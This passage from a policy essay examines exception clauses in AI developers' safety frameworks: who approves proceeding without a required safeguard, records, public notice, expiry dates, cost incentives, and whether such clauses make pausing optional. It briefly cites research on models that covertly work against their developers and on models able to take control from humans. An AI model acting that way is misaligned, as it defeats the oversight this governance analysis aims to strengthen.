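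The Next Web reported in 2026 that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. The company's current policy does not require a pause when a safeguard is missing in this way.

### How much the cases can show

These cases involve only three companies, and the public knows about them mainly from the companies' own documents. They show, for instance, that a leading developer can stop and restart a major training run, and can change a security standard days before applying it. It is unclear from these cases how often either happens, because nobody outside the companies knows how many late safeguards went unannounced.

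Self-reporting also makes companies hard to compare. The Midas Project could make a case against OpenAI partly because OpenAI discussed the disputed requirement in its system card and admitted the limits of its monitoring. A developer with a vaguer framework and a shorter system card would have given its critics much less evidence. The absence of known disputes may therefore mean that a company is safer or that it discloses less.

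No developer has announced an exception, and the reason is also unclear. Developers may have met their requirements on time, or they may have found it easier to amend or reinterpret a rule than to admit missing it. The Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex cases give some support to the second explanation, but two disputed cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic may have met the old standard anyway in the Opus 4 case.

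## Approval, records, notice and expiry as conditions on an exception

No leading developer appears to have announced an exception, so nobody knows how well the conditions in their frameworks would work. But regulators and industry bodies have used similar conditions for years, and outside reviewers have begun to examine how AI developers decide to proceed.

### What a record has to contain

A written rationale should let someone who had no part in the decision judge it months later. It has to identify the missing safeguard and the reason for the delay, describe the substitute and how staff tested it, and state how much risk remained and for whom. It should also include any objections from colleagues. The approver needs to sign and date it before release, because someone who writes a rationale afterwards already knows whether anything went wrong.

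A dated record helps outsiders judge whether a decision was justified when it was made, even if it turned out well. In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

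The record also needs the underlying results. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, and METR found that the survey summary counted one missing response as negative. A reader cannot find an error like that from the totals alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on material from an earlier review, including five redacted passages, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Even a good record leaves gaps that only its writers can fill, so a reviewer needs the right to question them.

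Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. The paper concerns models that covertly work against their developers, but the method would suit misuse filters too. Evaluators can test a claim that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts will get past a substitute safeguard, but they can do little with a claim that it is "robust".

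A decision to grant an exception can be fully documented and still be bad. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. Only an adequacy review would detect that a substitute safeguard was inadequate.

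### Who decides, who must consent and who only receives notice

If an exception requires a body's approval, that body can block it by doing nothing, because the developer can't release the model until the body approves. A body that only receives notice has to intervene to stop the exception, perhaps after customers have started using the model.

At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives can normally proceed without the Board's consent, so a decision still goes ahead if the directors are busy or divided. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require Board approval for models above a certain capability level, which they think would have relatively small downsides.

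Whoever approves an exception should not also be responsible for the launch. Someone whose success depends on a release is likely to read unclear evidence favourably, even unintentionally. Anthropic's current policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer approve models, interpret the policy and propose changes to it. The officer also receives reports of breaches, although staff can go to another executive.

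Most companies describe even less oversight. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75 percent for having a dedicated executive risk officer, but the median score among the twelve companies was zero. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Even independent directors get most of their information from management. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the NRC was independent of the reactor's owner but relied on the owner's false account of past inspections. An approver needs some evidence that does not come from the people asking for the exception.

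According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on LessWrong, Karnofsky considers it an advantage that a Risk Report cannot block a release, because this makes the report more likely to be honest and complete. The concern is reasonable, since staff may soften a sentence that could stop a release. A developer could reduce this pressure by basing the decision on a test that outsiders run, leaving staff free to write candidly about everything else.

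### Notice before or after the fact

If a company announces an exception before release, governments, customers and critics can object while the company can still delay the release. But attackers also learn that a safeguard is missing. This risk justifies withholding technical details, such as which kinds of question get past the old filters, but rarely justifies hiding the exception itself.

Notice given after the decision lets outsiders judge the company but not influence what it decides. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractor chats for 11 months. A rule requiring advance notice covers only gaps the company knows about. For other gaps, the notice deadline has to run from the day staff discover them.

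Redaction can make either kind of notice much less useful. Anthropic permits redactions for reasons including legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and the list is not exhaustive. The company discloses that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly. Readers then know that something is missing, but not whether it would change their minds.

A reviewer who has seen the redacted passages can tell readers whether the findings depend on them. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

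Anthropic has improved its terms for reviewers. It could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who agreed to do the work before the company announced new arrangements. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under those arrangements, six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess.

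The right to publish is much weaker than a right to withhold consent. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluators may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

### Expiry and the default halt

An expiry date with a default halt matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a model has run on interim measures for eight weeks, the permanent filters are still unfinished, and nobody has detected any misuse. The measures may be working, or the monitoring may have missed misuse. A default halt would remove the model at expiry unless someone showed that it was safe enough, whereas without an expiry date it would stay on sale until someone showed that it was dangerous.

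An exception's expiry date needs a fallback that staff can carry out. Federal agencies often missed the dates in their security plans and kept the systems running. A developer should warn customers that access may end and have an older model ready to take over, because executives are more likely to postpone a halt that nobody has prepared for.

Staff facing a deadline may also be tempted to declare a filter finished too early. To prevent this, the company should keep the original test and pass mark, even if it tests the filter only a week before the exception ends.

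A developer can halt for several weeks, though doing so sets it back against competitors. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would delay further if necessary.

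Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, before the company uses it for research to improve later models. Unlike an expiry date, which stops an activity when time runs out, the wait delays its start. This gives staff time to look for problems, but they may need longer.

### Repeated and simultaneous exceptions

Even if every exception ends on time, a developer can spend most of a year without a full set of safeguards. For example, a developer that releases one model each quarter and runs each on interim measures for 60 days lacks full safeguards for 240 days, or about two-thirds of the year. A yearly limit on the total days under exceptions, across all models, would prevent this.

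Simultaneous exceptions can add more risk than the same exceptions would separately, because safeguards often work in layers. Suppose a filter lets through 1 in 100 dangerous requests and monitoring misses 1 in 10 of those. If the two work independently, 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests succeeds. Replacing either safeguard with a temporary one that misses five times as many raises the rate to 5 in 1,000. Replacing both raises it to 25 in 1,000.

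### The conditions in different industries

The table compares three AI frameworks with the rules for nuclear plants, airliners and payment cards.

| Rules | Record | Approval | Notice | Expiry | Fallback | Limit on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, section 6.2 (2024–26) | A plan with no set contents | Two executives | Board and Trust | None | Withdraw the model or delete its weights | None |
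| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Risk Report | Two executives; also Board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Public, often afterwards | None | None in most cases | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Safeguards Report | Leadership, on expert advice | Public information for major deployments | None | No deployment until safeguards are sufficient | None |
| Nuclear repair times | Terms in the plant's licence | Regulator, in advance | Regulator, if a shutdown begins | Often hours or days | Shut down the reactor | Mostly the owner's own controls |
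| Airliner equipment lists | Logbook entry and placard | Regulator approves the list; captain accepts the aircraft | Next crew; regulator if the deadline moves | 3, 10 or 120 days for most items | Ground the aircraft | Usually one extension without the regulator's consent |
| Payment-card substitutes | Six-field worksheet | Usually an outside assessor | Bank or card brand | None, but yearly reassessment | Requirement counts as unmet | None, but existing duties cannot count as substitutes |

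None of the AI frameworks sets an expiry date or limits repeated exceptions.

### How far the comparison holds

The older industries have three advantages that AI developers mostly lack: records of past failures, known designs, and an outside regulator or assessor that checks the result. Some conditions depend on these advantages more than others:

- Calculating a time limit from risk requires failure data. Setting a fixed limit does not, as the original nuclear limits show.
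- Approving a list of substitutes in advance requires a known design. So does a precise comparison between a substitute and the original, although a published pass mark can partly replace it.
- Fully independent approval requires an outside body. A board committee and embedded evaluators can provide some of the same protection.
- A dated record, public notice, an approver with no role in the launch, an automatic fallback and a limit on repeats require none of the three.

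Stelling and colleagues' findings fit this division. Of the four areas they assessed, risk governance had the widest gap between the best existing practice (75 percent) and the median (20 percent). They suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods that researchers are still developing.

A more serious difference is that a reactor's broken generator used to work. Mechanics have repaired others like it and can estimate how long the job will take. A missing AI filter may never have worked, so developers are more likely to miss deadlines for AI safeguards. This makes the deadlines harder on developers but also more necessary, since an exception without a deadline might never end.

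Releasing a new model is also more like starting a reactor than keeping one running, and nuclear rules are stricter about starting. By this comparison, developers should face stricter rules for new models than for those already on sale.

### An illustrative clause

A clause that meets all these conditions could be quite short. The numbers below are a matter of judgement.

1. The developer does not deploy a model without a required safeguard, except under this clause. If a model already on sale lacks one, the developer accepts no new customers and has seven days to obtain an exception or withdraw the model.
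2. The substitute must pass the same test as the missing safeguard, with the same pass mark and number of attempts. Outside testers send the results directly to the board's safety committee.
3. The committee must consent before deployment. Nobody responsible for the launch may vote.
4. The developer records the missing safeguard, the reason for the delay, the substitute, the full test results, the remaining risk, any dissent and the events that would end the exception. An outside evaluator sees the whole record, may question staff and publishes an opinion.
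5. The developer announces the exception before deployment, or within three days of discovering the gap in a model already on sale. It may withhold details that would help attackers, but must say that it has done so.
6. The exception ends after 60 days. The committee may extend it once, by up to 30 days, if the substitute passes a new test.
7. If the exception ends or one of the recorded events occurs, access closes automatically until the required safeguard passes its test.
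8. The developer may have only one exception open for each type of threat, and may use at most 90 days for that threat in any 12 months across all its models.
9. An amendment that loosens this clause does not apply to models already trained.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example wants to release its model on 1 March 2027, but its misuse filters will not be ready until 26 April. Last year's filters let through five times as many dangerous answers and fail the test, so the developer cannot offer the model to all customers with those filters, and most have to wait eight weeks.

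The company can still propose access for a few vetted hospitals. The substitute must withstand all 300 attempts. The testers trick a hospital employee into revealing a password and get dangerous answers in four attempts. The company then requires a physical security key for every login, and the substitute passes a second round of 300. The committee consents, the company announces the exception, and the hospitals get access on 11 March, ten days late.

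The exception runs until 10 May, two weeks after the filters are due. If the filters slip by another eight weeks, to 21 June, the committee can extend the exception only to 9 June, so the hospitals would lose access for 12 days even if nothing had gone wrong. The company would also have used its 90 days, so it could not open another exception for biological weapons until March 2028.

Some developers would find this too strict and prefer to accept slightly more risk for a short time. They could replace the second condition with a published limit on the added risk, as nuclear regulators do, but they would need much better data on misuse to show they had stayed within it.

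## Whether exception clauses make halting optional

A promise to pause is worth less if the company that makes it can also excuse itself. Put as an argument, the charge against exception clauses has five premises:

1. The developer decides when the clause applies.
2. It gains from continuing.
3. It judges whether its substitute protections are good enough.
4. The exception need not end.
5. Using the exception costs the developer little.

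The conclusion is that a developer with an exception clause has not really promised to pause, and has only kept an option it would have had without any framework.

### Who decides when the clause applies

Developers generally decide for themselves whether a safeguard is missing and whether an exception covers the case. Anthropic's old policy limited this discretion somewhat by requiring the company to apply the stronger safeguards when its tests were inconclusive.

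In an October 2024 LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, readers disagreed about how much this was worth. One complained that the decision now rested on the personal judgement of two executives. Another replied that the executives could only approve or reject a report in which staff argued that the model was safely below the threshold. The critic withdrew that part of the complaint but still thought the triggers had become less objective. Under version 1.0, for example, one trigger was a model passing at least half of the tasks in an autonomy test.

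The correction is a fair reading of the policy, although the staff who write such a report work for the executives who receive it. The correction also doesn't apply to interim measures, which the executives could approve without such a report.

A developer knows its own models best, which is a reason to let it decide when an exception applies. But if the clause is vaguely worded, outsiders have much less to check that decision against than an inspector has when an airline mechanic decides that a heater is broken. The mechanic uses a list that a regulator has already approved, and the inspector can check the decision against it.

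### What the developer gains from continuing

A developer that continues without the required safeguards keeps its revenue and its competitive position. It also has reasons to stop, since a catastrophe could ruin it. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's pause commitment gave the company another reason, because deploying a model without adequate protections would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on new models in 2026, even though this put them at some disadvantage.

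Still, the incentives usually favour continuing. A delay hurts the company immediately, while the harm from a weak safeguard may never happen and would fall mostly on other people. Even sincere executives can misjudge a risk under those conditions.

### Who judges the substitute

Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. The people who assess the safeguards therefore owe their seats to the person who can overrule them.

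OpenAI's Board can reverse a decision, but Coggins and colleagues doubt that this is a reliable check. They cite the Board's failed attempt to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, to account in 2023, when it dismissed him and he returned within days. The episode shows that directors can struggle to use their formal powers, but it is weaker evidence about safety decisions, because reversing a release is much less drastic than dismissing a chief executive.

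Other companies' frameworks have a similar imbalance. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to proceed, the strongest part of their decision-making. But all twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. This can change quickly, as Anthropic has since given up its veto over one group of evaluators' conclusions.

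A company that judges its own substitute for a required safeguard may still judge it correctly. The premise is strongest for standards such as "acceptable" risk, because the company also sets the threshold for meeting them.

### Whether the exception ends

This premise holds for the leading AI frameworks, none of which sets an expiry date for its exception. A developer still has a commercial reason to end an exception that annoys its customers, but it has no such reason if customers never notice the exception or if the exception depends on a rival's behaviour.

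### What an exception costs

A simple model shows how these premises work together. Assume that a developer cares only about money. It then continues whenever:

**cost of invoking the exception + cost of interim measures < cost of delay**

Suppose the required safeguards are 60 days late and each day of delay costs the company $50 million, so waiting would cost $3 billion. If interim measures cost $100 million for the whole period, the company saves $2.9 billion by using the exception. It would halt only if using the exception cost more than that, the equivalent of 58 days of delay, in fines, departing staff or lost customers. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so it would make little difference.

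Now suppose the exception expires after 30 days, and the company must then withdraw the model until the safeguards are ready.

| | Wait | Exception with no expiry | Exception with a 30-day expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | $3 billion | None | $1.5 billion |
| Cost of interim measures | None | $100 million | $50 million |
| Total | $3 billion | $100 million | $1.55 billion |
| Saving if the safeguards are ready on day 30 | $1.5 billion | $50 million | $1.5 billion |

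Even with the expiry, the company does better by using the exception than by waiting, so it can still be expected to continue. But it faces half the original delay once the exception expires, so finishing the safeguards within 30 days is worth up to $1.5 billion. That would justify spending heavily on extra engineers and testers. Without an expiry, finishing in half the time would save only $50 million.

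The incentive weakens if staff expect the deadline to move. For example, if they think there is a 90% chance that executives will extend the exception to day 60, finishing on day 30 is worth only about $200 million.

The example also assumes that interim measures do not reduce sales. If the company could serve only a few vetted hospitals, which bring in 5 percent of its revenue, it would lose $2.85 billion in sales and spend $100 million on the measures. Using the exception would then save only $50 million compared with waiting. The claim that exceptions cost little therefore holds mainly when the interim measures barely restrict the product.

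Real developers care about more than money, and some customers would buy later. If nine in ten did, the 60-day delay would cost $300 million, still three times the cost of the interim measures.

### Setting a price in advance

Governments face a similar problem when they negotiate trade agreements. In *The optimal design of international trade institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modelled countries that set trade barriers repeatedly and sometimes face unexpected political pressure to raise them. They found that an escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach and more durable. A country that uses the clause accepts a penalty, which the parties negotiate beforehand so that using the clause is neither too easy nor too hard.

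An AI developer could do something similar by agreeing to pay $40 million into an independent safety fund for each day it runs on interim measures. In the example, 60 days would cost $2.5 billion, including the measures. The exception would still be cheaper than waiting, but finishing the required safeguards one day early would save about $42 million instead of less than $2 million. The charge would also give the company a reason to hurry from the first day, whereas an expiry date matters most as it approaches.

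The comparison with trade is imperfect because governments can retaliate against a country that refuses to pay, while the public has no easy way to collect from a developer that made a voluntary promise.

### "Pauses done right"

In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its first policy, supporters of safety frameworks were already debating whether developers would stop when required. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended the approach in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, and should ask developers and governments to write that condition into their policies. He sympathised with people who wanted to stop AI development altogether, but did not think this was realistic yet.

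Hubinger described how he hoped events would unfold, and his account included no exception clauses. Developers would promise to stop at certain capability levels until they met safety targets, and governments would then turn these promises into binding rules. Eventually, a developer whose model might be able to take control from humans would have to prove that it understood how the model worked. Otherwise, the developer could not build larger models until researchers solved the problem.

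He also thought companies would agree more readily to strict conditions on future models, because people give up future value more easily than value they already have. This is a good reason to ask for commitments early, but also a reason to doubt that companies will keep them. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company is about to earn the revenue it was earlier willing to give up.

One commenter warned that safety advocates might secure a policy they expected to lead to a pause, only to find that developers interpreted it differently and continued when the time came. Regulators might even support the developers, because they would be doing everything that seemed practical. Hubinger agreed that this was a serious concern and said it was partly why he wanted more public scrutiny of the policies.

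By early 2025, another commenter thought Hubinger's title was wrong about voluntary policies but might be roughly right about government-enforced ones. The commenter saw no likely way to get reasonable policies from 80 percent of companies in the time available. Hubinger had considered that level of adoption a promising point for governments to regulate the remaining companies.

In later discussion of *RSPs are pauses done right*, a reader quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky said that a promise to pause regardless of what others did "was never the intent". Karnofsky helped develop the idea of RSPs, so this is useful evidence of what some of its designers wanted. But it doesn't settle what Anthropic promised, because other people inside and outside the company understood the policy as a commitment to pause.

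Later events have supported the commenter's warning. Anthropic dropped its pause rule in 2026, before the rule had forced it into a long halt. But it did so by replacing the policy, not by invoking an exception, so removing section 6.2 from the old policy would not have prevented the change.

### Would a stricter rule survive?

Defenders of exceptions argue that no company would adopt a rule without them, or that a company that did would break or rewrite the rule under pressure. Rosendorff and Milner's model supports the general idea, but only for exceptions that carry a penalty for use. Section 6.2 had an equivalence test and a fallback, but no penalty, public announcement or expiry.

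Anthropic's experience provides little evidence for or against the argument. The company kept version 1.0, which had few exceptions, for about 13 months, and the versions with section 6.2 and the competitor exception for about 16 months. It then replaced those versions without having publicly used the competitor exception. Flexibility did not make the policy last, although a completely rigid policy might have ended sooner.

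Williams and Freund describe three choices Anthropic had in 2026: pause when protections were inadequate, keep the pause rule and use the competitor exception, or drop the rule openly. They prefer the third because, in their view, pausing would have meant falling behind, and relying on the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding more. Their criticism applies only to exceptions that depend on marginal risk, since a company that uses a different but equally protective safeguard need not make claims about its rivals.

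### If the substitute protects equally well

A clause that requires substitute safeguards to be as protective as the required ones does not lower the standard, at least on paper. If they are, halting is optional, but this is no cause for concern.

This is the best defence of section 6.2, though not of competitor exceptions, and it again raises the question of who judges the substitute. A company can fairly say that its standard has not changed if it must convince an outside tester, but if it only has to convince its own executives, it is asking the public to trust them.

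### The bar on training stronger models

Section 6.2 barred Anthropic from training comparable or stronger models until ASL-3 security was ready, and interim measures could not replace this one halt. Anthropic also promised to warn staff that such pauses might happen and to rehearse emergencies, including a pause in training. It would have had little reason to prepare for a pause that it regarded as purely theoretical.

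Anthropic's bar on training without good enough security is a clear counterexample to the claim that an exception clause makes every halt optional. But Anthropic itself decided when its security was good enough. There is also no public sign that the bar ever stopped a training run, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have obeyed it if doing so had seriously hurt the company. Anthropic later removed the bar along with the rest of the policy.

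### Open exceptions and quiet reinterpretation

A developer that openly uses an exception reveals that a required safeguard is missing. If it instead decides that the requirement never applied, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, the public may learn only that the company considers itself compliant. The commenter who criticised Hubinger's title in 2025 still thought voluntary policies were useful if companies were open about when they would proceed without reasonable safety.

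This is a strong argument for public exceptions, but section 6.2 let Anthropic keep its interim measures private. Making exceptions public also gives a developer a reason to quietly reinterpret a requirement instead, so it would have to publish important interpretations too, before relying on them.

Some frameworks have become more flexible without any formal exception. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places between two 2025 versions of its framework. The later 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a deployment by its marginal risk relative to competitors, which the previous version did not. Neither company clearly justified the changes.

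Stelling and colleagues add that this flexibility may suit a framework that mainly helps a company learn how to manage new risks, but is a bigger problem when governments and the public use the framework to hold the company to account. The second use is harder to dismiss now that California penalises companies that break their own frameworks. Their analysis also suggests that critics should worry about discretion throughout a framework, not only in the clause labelled as an exception.

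### Permitted, likely or unsafe

People who say that exception clauses make halting optional may mean that the clauses permit a developer to continue, make the developer more likely to continue, or make continuing unsafe. Each claim needs different evidence.

A framework's text is enough to determine whether an exception clause lets a company continue training or deploying. Most do, since that is their purpose, though a framework may still forbid some activities, as Anthropic's did with training. Coggins and colleagues' method suits this question, but it cannot show what executives would do.

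Whether an exception clause makes continuing more likely depends on what the developer would have done without it. Suppose a developer's safeguards are late ten times. Without a clause, it pauses three times and avoids pausing the other seven by amending or reinterpreting the rule. With a clause, it pauses once and uses the exception nine times. The clause was used nine times but prevented only two pauses. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. The cost model gives some reason to expect that a clause makes continuing more likely, but the 2026 rewrite suggests that developers have other ways to avoid a pause.

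An exception clause may also affect safety by changing how the developer continues, as well as how often. If continuing once with no substitute for the missing safeguards adds 10 points of risk and a pause adds none, the developer in the example adds 70 points without a clause, because it continues seven times. If the clause makes it use interim measures that halve the risk, the nine exceptions add 45 points, so the public is safer even though the developer pauses less often. But if the interim measures remove only a fifth of the risk, the total is 72 points, slightly worse than having no clause.

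A developer could also pass this test individually while the industry became more dangerous, if several companies relaxed their safeguards at once. Applying the test also requires knowing how well the substitute safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had proved in its framework that even its ordinary deployment safeguards were sufficient for the thresholds it had set, so outsiders have little basis for estimating how much protection a temporary replacement would give.
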